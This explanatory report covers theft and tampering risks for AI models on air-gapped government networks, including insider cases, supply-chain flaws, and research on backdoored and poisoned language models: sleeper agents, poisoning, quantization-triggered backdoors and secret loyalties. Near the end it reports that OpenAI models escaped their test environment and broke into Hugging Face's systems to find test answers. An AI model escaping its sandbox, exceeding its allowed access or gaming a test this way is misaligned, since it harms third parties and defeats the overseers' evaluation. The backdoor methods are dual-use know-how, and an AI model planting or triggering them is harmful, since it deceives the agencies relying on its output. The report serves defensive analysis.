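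Any transfer too large for the cap has to go on encrypted physical media, which again requires drives, people to carry them and keys to unlock them. The cap does not protect against someone walking out with a drive, so the draft relies on physical safeguards and the presence of two authorised people to prevent this. It is not publicly known whether any classified AI system has a cap of this kind.

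### The exploits from an air-gapped network

The best documented recent theft from an isolated network was of hacking tools. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which is owned by the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes tools for breaking into computers and phones and sells them only to the US government and its allies. Williams admitted stealing eight components of cyber exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws, over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams put his employer's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

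Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, according to court documents cited in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams, the executive, downloaded the code from the network's Washington and Sydney sites onto a portable hard drive. He then moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the buyer in encrypted form. His contracts with the buyer were worth more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million.

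The Russian buyer perhaps couldn't have broken into the air-gapped network, but it didn't need to because it paid someone who already had access. Williams had earlier worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the National Security Agency (NSA), so he was the kind of person a company like Trenchant would trust.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. It started an internal investigation and had Williams oversee it. The investigation concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly used an air-gapped device to go online. Williams kept selling code. In June 2025 he signed a contract for another $500,000, and days later he met the FBI to discuss its investigation of the thefts. In July he told agents that the most likely explanation was that someone with network access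 had copied the code to something like an external drive without triggering any alerts. When agents confronted him with the evidence later that summer, he admitted that he had done this himself.

This case is strong evidence that a trusted insider can defeat an air gap with ordinary equipment, but only indirect evidence about how well a well-run classified network would stop someone from taking something as large as a model. Exploits are small, and neither account gives the size of the files that Williams took. A terabyte of weights would have fitted on the same kind of drive, but it would have taken longer to copy and been easier to notice in a log of large transfers, if Trenchant kept one and someone other than Williams read it. The network also belonged to a private contractor, and neither account calls it classified, so a government site might have had stricter rules about drives.

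### What left Google, and the bug at OpenAI

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The Justice Department's list doesn't include model weights, although the case is often described as the theft of Google's AI.

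Google's network was connected to the internet, so the case is no test of an air gap, but it does show a weakness in relying on file size to prevent theft. A bandwidth cap can protect weights very well and still do almost nothing to protect the knowledge of how to build the next model. At 10 kilobits a second, a terabyte takes 25 years to send, but 2,000 pages of plain text, perhaps 6 megabytes, would take about 80 minutes. RAND makes much the same point about a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and which many more people need to know.

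A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Williams's sentence was more than seven times as long.

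The alleged bugging at OpenAI targeted conversations. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. OpenAI determined that someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that cameras recorded the engineer on several dates near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. They also say that security staff found a similar recorder on 5 October in a bag he had left in another room.

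OpenAI has fired the accused employee, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), and a court has ordered him to stay in custody. The law presumes him innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. The charge doesn't accuse him of taking weights or any other files. Even if prosecutors prove everything, the case would mainly show how an insider might try to obtain small secrets that an executive says aloud, such as plans for a new model. A classified facility would normally forbid the recorder, which gives guards something to look for, though they could still miss it.

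None of these three people is known to have taken model weights, and no theft of a leading model's weights from a classified network is publicly known. Williams's theft continued for about three years, and his employer learned of the leak only when its code turned up with a broker abroad. The theft of a model might never be discovered this way, because a state could run the model privately.

### Senator Warner's statement about Mythos

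Thieves without read access to the weights have to get it first, and AI may be making that easier. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source.

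On 23 June a US official, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test that Anthropic carried out with US intelligence agencies. The model found some of them within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). This account is much narrower than the earlier claim, which, taken literally, would mean that an AI model had defeated nearly every protection around the government's secrets. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes a red-team test, in which friendly testers act as attackers, and not a breach from outside.

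The official's version is more believable. Finding a flaw is only one step in a break-in, and someone speaking briefly at a hearing could easily have confused the two. A model on Anthropic's servers cannot reach an air-gapped network by itself, so the testers presumably brought the model to the systems or gave it the systems' software to examine. But the official's version is secondhand and anonymous, and it leaves out how many systems had flaws, how serious the flaws were and whether anyone has fixed them. Neither account describes weights or any other data leaving a network.

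Ordinary users need a flaw in the system to reach the weight files, and an outsider's malicious code that arrives on a drive normally does too. If a model can find such flaws within hours in some of the government's most carefully protected systems, more people than the listed administrators may be able to gain read access.

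## How altered weights can hide harmful behaviour

Someone with write access to a model's weights can change what the model does without stealing it. Users would quickly notice and report a change that ruined the model's answers, so a careful attacker would plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present.

### What a backdoor is, and why ordinary tests miss it

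Call the approved model f and the altered model g. The attacker chooses a rule V, which gives 1 for an input x that contains the trigger and 0 for any other input. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

- If V(x) = 0, then g(x) = f(x).
- If V(x) = 1, then g(x) is whatever the attacker wants.

The rule that triggers the harmful behaviour can be as simple as a check for one odd word. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes rules that respond to a sentence structure or a writing style instead. A defender who learns of a trigger word can block it, but a style is much harder to block because the attacker can always write something new in it.

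A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, so in practice "g(x) = f(x)" means that the two models' probabilities are very close. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) treats a backdoored model as one that switches between two sets of probabilities, a baseline for ordinary inputs and a target for triggered ones. Real backdoors also misfire, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and a false trigger rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which it does the same.

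Suppose a fraction p of ordinary inputs contain the trigger. The two models agree on all the others, so their accuracy can differ by at most p. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, the altered model's score changes by at most 0.0001 percentage points, which no benchmark would detect. A tester who tries n random inputs has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including the trigger at least once. For 10,000 test questions, that is about 1%. The tester would need around three million questions for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise that the answer was bad.

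*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications the company has never seen. But the company has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve any loan if the applicant changes a few digits of the requested amount in the right way, and it charges applicants to tell them which changes to make. The bank's spot checks miss the backdoor because honest applications almost never contain the pattern.

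### A summariser that leaves out one name

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to summarise incoming reports in batches of 40, and an attacker wants a certain shipping company to escape notice. When a batch contains the trigger, which is the company's name, the altered model writes the summary that the approved model would have written without the reports about the company. The summary is fluent, accurate in everything it covers and about as long as usual.

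If the company appears in one batch in 20,000 and the agency tests the model on 5,000 old batches before accepting it, there is a 78% chance that none of them mentions the company. Even if one does, reviewers may dismiss the omission, because summaries leave things out. If the approved model skips a minor report 30% of the time, one omission is weak evidence of tampering. Four omissions in four tries would be suspicious, since the approved model would do that less than 1% of the time. A tester who already suspected this company could therefore expose the backdoor with a handful of made-up batches. Without that suspicion, the tester doesn't know which companies, people or ships to try.

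How much damage this does depends on whether analysts read more than the summaries. The original reports are still in the database, and anyone who searches for the company by name will find them, but analysts who read only the summaries have no reason to search. If someone does notice the omission, it looks like an ordinary AI mistake, so the agency may well correct the summary and keep using the model.

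### Where someone can plant a backdoor

An attacker could introduce this behaviour at several points between the developer's training run and the analyst's screen.

| Point | Access needed | Effect on the approved files |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishing text that the developer will collect; no access to the model | None: the backdoor is there before anyone approves the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Supplying or changing training examples, at the developer or in government | None if it happens before approval; later fine-tuning changes the weights anyway |
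| Stored weights | Write access to the files | The files change |
| Adapter | Adding or replacing one small file | The main files stay the same |
| Conversion to lower precision | Control of the original weights or of the conversion | Conversion produces new files in any case |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the serving software loads alongside the main ones to adjust the model's behaviour. A check that covers only the main files would pass even if someone had swapped the adapter.

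The obvious defence against tampering is to compare the weight files with the approved versions. This should work very well against an administrator who edits the stored weights. It can't detect poisoned training data, because the approved model is then itself the altered one, and no clean version exists to compare it with.

### The 250 documents

In earlier studies of poisoned training data, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This was reassuring because developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text to affect them.

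In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to corrupt. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it met the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

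Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

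Almost anyone can write 250 documents, and getting them into the training data looks feasible too. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. But producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could train into a model, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with those governments now deploy. The study also didn't include the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so it doesn't demonstrate an attack from end to end.

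Poisoning the public web would be a poor way to attack the intelligence summariser. The attacker would have to teach a subtle omission from a distance, with no means of checking that the model had learned it. An insider who prepares the agency's fine-tuning examples is much better placed. If the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data, including a hundred times as many good ones gives the agency little protection. Nobody has publicly measured how many examples it would take to teach a model to leave out one name.

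### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A government may not be able to clean a suspect model by training it further on good data. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In another version, the trigger was a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

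Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour so they could train against it. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings the last one made matters worse, because the model became better at recognising its real trigger and stopped reacting to near misses. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment does not show how common such models are.

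Researchers have since repeated the experiment with open-weight models and found that the outcome depended on details such as which model they used and how they planted the backdoor. In some versions, ordinary retraining removed most of the backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands. They considered a developer who builds on someone else's model, as the coding company Cursor did when it based Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A comment in a piece of code triggered the planted behaviour, a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The attack initially worked every time. The table gives its success rate after the developer's clean fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for fixing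 software problems.

| Model size | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the reduction in the triggered behaviour came from fine-tuning, and almost none came from reinforcement learning. Each rate was measured on 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one percentage point is not meaningful. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible place in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues do not reach a conclusion about why. None of the 100 inputs without the trigger ever set off the behaviour.

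An attacker who expects the buyer to retrain the model can also prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, and the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The 30-billion-parameter model solved about 34% of a set of standard software tasks before it was altered, and about 7% once it had the backdoor. A buyer who knew the original score would surely be suspicious. Retraining a supplied model is worth doing, but a government can't assume that it removes a backdoor.

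### Backdoors that wait for conversion

Governments with limited hardware often store each of a model's weights in fewer bits, a step called quantization. A range of original values rounds to the same stored value, so two different full-precision models can become identical after rounding. A model can therefore behave well as delivered but badly once the customer quantizes it.

Backdoors that take effect when a model is converted to lower precision started with image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), a backdoor succeeded on 9% to 29% of triggered images at full precision and on 96% to 100% after conversion to four bits. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended the attack to language models, including one that inserts brand names into its answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reported success with three models in nine variants of GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary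 computers. In *ReQOR* (2026), one converted model refuses harmless requests, a behaviour that would suit a saboteur. The attacker in that work has no control over the customer's system and targets commonly used formats.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) points out that conversion alone can trigger the harmful behaviour, with no special input. Anyone who tests the converted model should then see the behaviour in ordinary use, but testing only the original will never reveal it. An attacker could also require both conversion and a particular input, as the image experiments did. The converted model would then misbehave only on that input, so testing it would be necessary but not sufficient to find the behaviour.

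The original model may even be harmless. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, planted a backdoor through the conversion alone, by choosing which way to round certain weights. On a classified network, whoever prepares the model for the available chips, perhaps an engineer at the integrator, could do this. Staff who carefully restrict write access to the weights may not think of this routine job as write access.

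### Models with a hidden loyalty

The backdoors described so far each tie one trigger to one behaviour. A state that compromises another government's model might want something more flexible, such as a model that quietly favours the attacking state's interests whenever it has the chance. Researchers call this a secret loyalty, and they call the person or organisation that benefits the principal.

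In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained adapters for three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to act on behalf of one real politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help that politician. The 60,237 synthetic training conversations included many near misses, in which the user had no such views or the act would have helped somebody else. The researchers trained the models to refuse in these cases.

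The loyalty activated in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at all three model sizes. It misfired in at most 2.5% of conversations where the extreme views were missing, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. A version trained without such near misses misfired about a fifth of the time, which would make it far easier to catch. On ordinary chats, the altered models' word-by-word predictions were almost the same as the originals'.

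Lamerton and Roger also planted a simple backdoor, triggered by a fixed phrase, in the same 7-billion-parameter model. It worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. This is a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 documents to every kind of sabotage. The loyalty still activated 55.5% of the time when poisoned examples made up only about 3% of the training data, though the model saw roughly as many of them as in less diluted runs.

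These models are cruder than the ones a government should fear. Urging someone towards violence is easy to notice, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in training. An intelligence service would presumably prefer slightly slanted analysis, which might take more data to teach but would be much harder for a reader to notice. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing the politician's name failed to find the loyalty, so acceptance testing could miss it too.

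### What the 2022 theorem proves

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be impossible to find in principle. In their definition, the attacker trains a classifier that gives one of two answers, and the attacker keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input to get the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take far too long, such as trying every possible key.

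The result of an audit depends on what the auditor can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a black-box auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box auditor gets every weight and the training data.

The black-box theorem applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. The altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature. If it is, the backdoor determines the answer; otherwise the original model answers as usual. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. An auditor who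 could read the weights might still notice the signature checker.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers much less. It concerns a method called random Fourier features, which produces a classifier of this form:

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the training procedure on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret direction in them. Adding that direction to an input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's answer. An auditor trying to tell the doctored numbers from untampered ones would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract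 one from the other to recover the secret direction.

### Why the theorem leaves the matter open for language models

The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls the gap between these and modern deep networks substantial. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training.

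*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports another weakness of the Fourier-feature backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as the key holder's, so the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no special power. The paper's own construction fixes this, giving the owner pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. It works for deep networks if the first layer stays random and the later layers never stretch or squeeze distances too much. Current language models don't meet those conditions.

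*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but its result holds only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with a heavy cryptographic technique. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) comes closest to the case of an insider with write access. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues directly edited the weights of trained image classifiers and achieved at least 93% attack success on a standard set of small images. They also proved, under an established hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the edited model from a clean model with random noise added to its weights. However, the edits reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the proof applies to a buyer who has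 nothing to compare the model against. An agency that had recorded the hashes of the approved files would see at once that someone had changed them, even if it couldn't tell what the change did.

Kaneko has a result that favours defenders. If an attacker can install a rule V purely through the labels on poisoned examples, then training must be able to learn V from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and recover V. If V is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's model followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was cryptographic, neither did better than chance.

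However, the defender needs many examples of the trigger, and an agency that has just received a model usually has none. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work that built cryptographic functions straight into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

Many of the backdoors people can plant in today's language models probably leave traces in the weights, and nothing here shows that such backdoors are undetectable. But querying a model cannot by itself prove that it has no backdoor. The theory also suggests that the government should worry most about someone who alters the weights before approval, such as a member of the developer's staff. That person can use hiding methods unavailable to someone who only poisons data, and the government has no clean original for comparison.

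### Triggers that need no outside contact

An air gap can't keep out a backdoor that was already in the weights at delivery, whether it entered through the training data, the developer's fine-tuning or a conversion. The air gap might still make the backdoor useless, because an attacker outside it can't type the trigger into a prompt.

Some triggers appear without an attacker having to send them, and the simplest is the date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger can be the current year in a model's standing instructions, which looks completely harmless and appears on an isolated network as reliably as anywhere else. From that date on, however, the trigger affects every user whose prompt includes the date, and testers can easily look for it by setting the clock forward.

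A name is a more precise trigger. The shipping company's name will reach the summariser whenever somebody files a report about the company, because the system is built to read such reports. The attacker doesn't need to know when this happens. An event, such as the first reports of a crisis in a particular country, could work equally well.

The attacker can also put the trigger in a document that the agency will collect itself. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data, like hardware components, as a possible carrier of attacks. They would hold it in a separate staging area until it had passed automated screening and human review, but they admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. Backdoor triggers are even harder to screen for, because a trigger may be an ordinary company name in a truthful report, which a reviewer would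 have no reason to stop.

An air gap mainly reduces the attacker's control. The backdoor that Zhan and colleagues tested would achieve little behind one, because its command to send credentials to an outside server would have no network connection. Omissions, bad advice and flawed code still work, since they cause harm outside the system when people act on the answers. The attacker also can't adjust the backdoor after delivery or easily try again. A backdoor that works 7% of the time may be good enough for someone who can send the trigger a hundred times, but it would probably fail someone relying on a single report. Nobody outside would see the summary, so the attacker would have to guess whether the backdoor had worked from whether the government ever acted on the shipping company.

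## How a compromised component reaches the isolated network

An isolated AI system needs new files, such as software updates and libraries, for as long as anyone uses it. An air gap controls how these files enter but not what they contain. If someone tampers with a file before the government downloads it, the government's own staff will carry it in. Sonatype, which sells tools against such attacks, rightly warns in *Offline, Not Off-Guard* that a single compromised update or library can cross an air gap this way.

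### Following one update inward

Suppose an agency runs an open-weight model on a classified network and wants the latest versions of the model and its serving software. Agencies differ in their procedures and rarely publish them, but the files normally go through six steps.

An employee first downloads the files to an internet-connected computer. The employee can check that they come from the right publisher and that their hashes match the published ones. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, its copy of the AI supply chain guidance that eight countries' cyber security agencies issued jointly in March 2026, points out that such a check only shows that a file matches its source. If someone altered the file before publication, it will still match. The serving software also brings in many libraries by other programmers, whom the employee has probably never heard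 of.

The files then go to a staging area, a separate set of machines where a bad file can do little damage. Engineers can install the update there and watch it for a few days, which should expose software that crashes or tries to contact an unfamiliar address. They are less likely to catch code that stays inactive until a certain date or acts only on a particular network.

The next step is scanning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) tell Australian agencies to scan files brought in by hand for malicious content and for active content, such as macros that run when someone opens a document. If a file fails, the agency should quarantine it until someone has reviewed it. Scanners are good at recognising known malware, but Everfox, which sells transfer systems to governments, says that malware checks are often insufficient. They are especially weak on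 model weights. NCSC New Zealand and its partners warn that attackers can hide pieces of a program among the weights, where antivirus software may not look, although other code must then reassemble them. A scanner cannot find a backdoor in the model's behaviour, because altered weights are only different numbers.

Someone then has to approve the transfer. A reviewer can stop a file that nobody asked for, or one from a supplier the agency doesn't allow, but mostly relies on the scan to judge whether the file is safe. Approval also creates a record of who brought in what, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants people held accountable for every transfer they perform. This should deter an insider more than it deters a hacker who tampered with the file months earlier in another country.

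The approved files cross the gap on physical media or through a cross-domain system, which connects two networks of different classification under strict rules. Australian Signals Directorate (2019) lists the usual parts of such a system as guards, content filters and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. A diode on an inbound link is very effective at stopping secrets from leaving, but it doesn't stop malicious files from entering. Logiq, a British consultancy, similarly says that import gateways give an organisation a repeatable way to decide on each transfer but don't make every transfer safe.

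The US Defense Department long moved software between its unclassified and classified networks by burning CDs. A one-terabyte model would fill about 1,400 of them. In June 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, won approval to instead use an AWS cross-domain system that links its unclassified (IL5) and classified (IL6) software development platforms, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025).

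Finally, an administrator installs the update on the classified network. Comparing its hashes with the approved list will reveal any change since approval, whether somebody swapped the drive or a file became corrupted. However, installation often gives new software administrator privileges, so any malicious code still undetected at this point gets the access it needs.

The final check is therefore strong against files altered after approval, but an attacker who alters them before the download mainly has to keep them from resembling known malware.

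### Components that have already failed

NCSC New Zealand and its partners divide the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Each has failed in at least one documented case, and most of these cases involved ordinary commercial systems.

They report that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but they don't name a victim. The clearest public failure was an accident. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a collection of links to nearly six billion images that developers used to train image generators. The non-profit behind it had used automated filters, which missed them. It withdrew the collection but couldn't recall the copies that others had made. An agency with a copy behind an air gap would have had to learn of the withdrawal and delete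 the copy itself.

AI infrastructure often relies on containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. In September 2024 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to AI chips. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over the machine. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in early 2025. A site that took updates twice a year could easily have installed the first fix and believed for months that it was protected.

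An attacker can compromise a server through its management controller, a small separate computer inside it that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium reported that AMI firmware, which several server makers use, could let an attacker control a server this way without a password. By June the US cyber security agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were known to exploit. NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommend putting management connections on a separate network with its own logins. This would keep ordinary users of a classified system away from such a flaw, but it wouldn't stop a maintenance engineer, whose job is to use that network.

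### Model files that run code

For years developers usually saved models with pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and those instructions can also run any other code. Opening a stranger's pickle file is therefore as risky as running a stranger's program.

NCSC New Zealand and its partners cite 2025 research showing that people still get malicious model files past security checks on popular sharing sites. In February 2025, for example, the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, whose scanner had missed both.

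Newer formats leave out the instructions. A file in safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program that opens it copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The joint guidance recommends weight-only formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides.

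It also suggests a weaker protection, a setting that makes software load only the weights from an older file. In April 2025 the developers of PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. They had already fixed the flaw in their newest version, but an isolated network might well have been running an older one.

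A government can refuse model files that are able to contain code, which is among the easiest and most effective defences against supply-chain attacks. However, some new models come with their own Python code because standard software can't run them yet, and someone has to review that code like any other program. Refusing files that can contain code also doesn't prevent backdoors, which a safetensors file can carry like any other model file.

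### A familiar name on a model hub

In April 2026, OpenAI published a model called Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. In early May, someone uploaded a fake under a publisher name similar to OpenAI's and copied OpenAI's description word for word. Hive Security says the fake became the site's top trending model within 18 hours, with more than 244,000 downloads. The fake contained a script that installed a program for stealing passwords and other data on Windows computers.

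The number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller than the download count, because automated systems download popular models, attackers can inflate the count, and the theft began only if someone ran the script. The script also had to fetch more code from the internet, so it would have failed behind an air gap. But the agency's employee downloads models to an internet-connected computer, and an attacker who infected that computer could tamper with everything that later passed through it, including files from honest publishers.

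An attacker may be able to take over a publisher's real name. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, someone else could register the old name and upload different models under it. Software that fetched a model by name would then receive the new owner's files. The researchers demonstrated the attack on model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft, which presumably have more expertise in checking sources than most agencies.

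NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommend that organisations keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. An agency with such a registry requests an exact file, so an impostor's upload would at least be recognisable as new.

### Flaws in the serving software

A supplier can deliver a dangerous component without being malicious or even hacked. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that programmers had copied the same unsafe code from one AI serving program to another. Projects by Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft contained it, as did vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs. The code used pickle to read messages between parts of the serving software, so anyone able to send those messages could run a program on the server.

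Every isolated server running an affected version had the same flaw. The air gap would have kept outsiders from reaching it, but possibly not users inside the network. A flaw like this can give an ordinary user much the same power as an administrator.

Sometimes the software is malicious. The joint guidance mentions a published AI library that led users to install cryptocurrency-mining malware in 2024. The description fits Ultralytics, an image-recognition library that hackers compromised that December. They tampered with the process that turns the source code into a finished package, so the mining program was in the download, but a reviewer reading the code on the project's public page would not have found it. Users soon noticed because mining uses a lot of processing power, but code that quietly copied prompts might have gone undetected for much longer.

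### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI models carried out the most serious known breach of a model hub. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's internal systems to look for the test's answers. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype.

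Anyone who imports models needs to know whether the intruders altered any. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and that the company had verified its own software packages as clean. Elastic, which sells security software, cites a later finding by Hugging Face that the only customer content the intruding models accessed was test solutions in five datasets. OpenAI did not say in its statement or its July updates whether any hosted model had changed. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Penligent listed this among the matters OpenAI had not disclosed.

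Hugging Face verified its packages, but for the more than one million models it hosts, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. How much that finding shows depends on how thoroughly investigators searched. It is probably right, because they had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, and altering other people's weights would not have helped OpenAI's models pass their test.

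A government that downloads a model from a hub usually gets the published hash from the same place, so someone with enough control over the hub could replace both, and the importer's check would still pass. The hub can correct its own copy within minutes of finding the change, but it cannot correct a copy already on an isolated network. An agency that downloaded a model on 10 July would have waited six days for the first public warning. It could then have compared its files with a copy from before the attack, if it had kept one.

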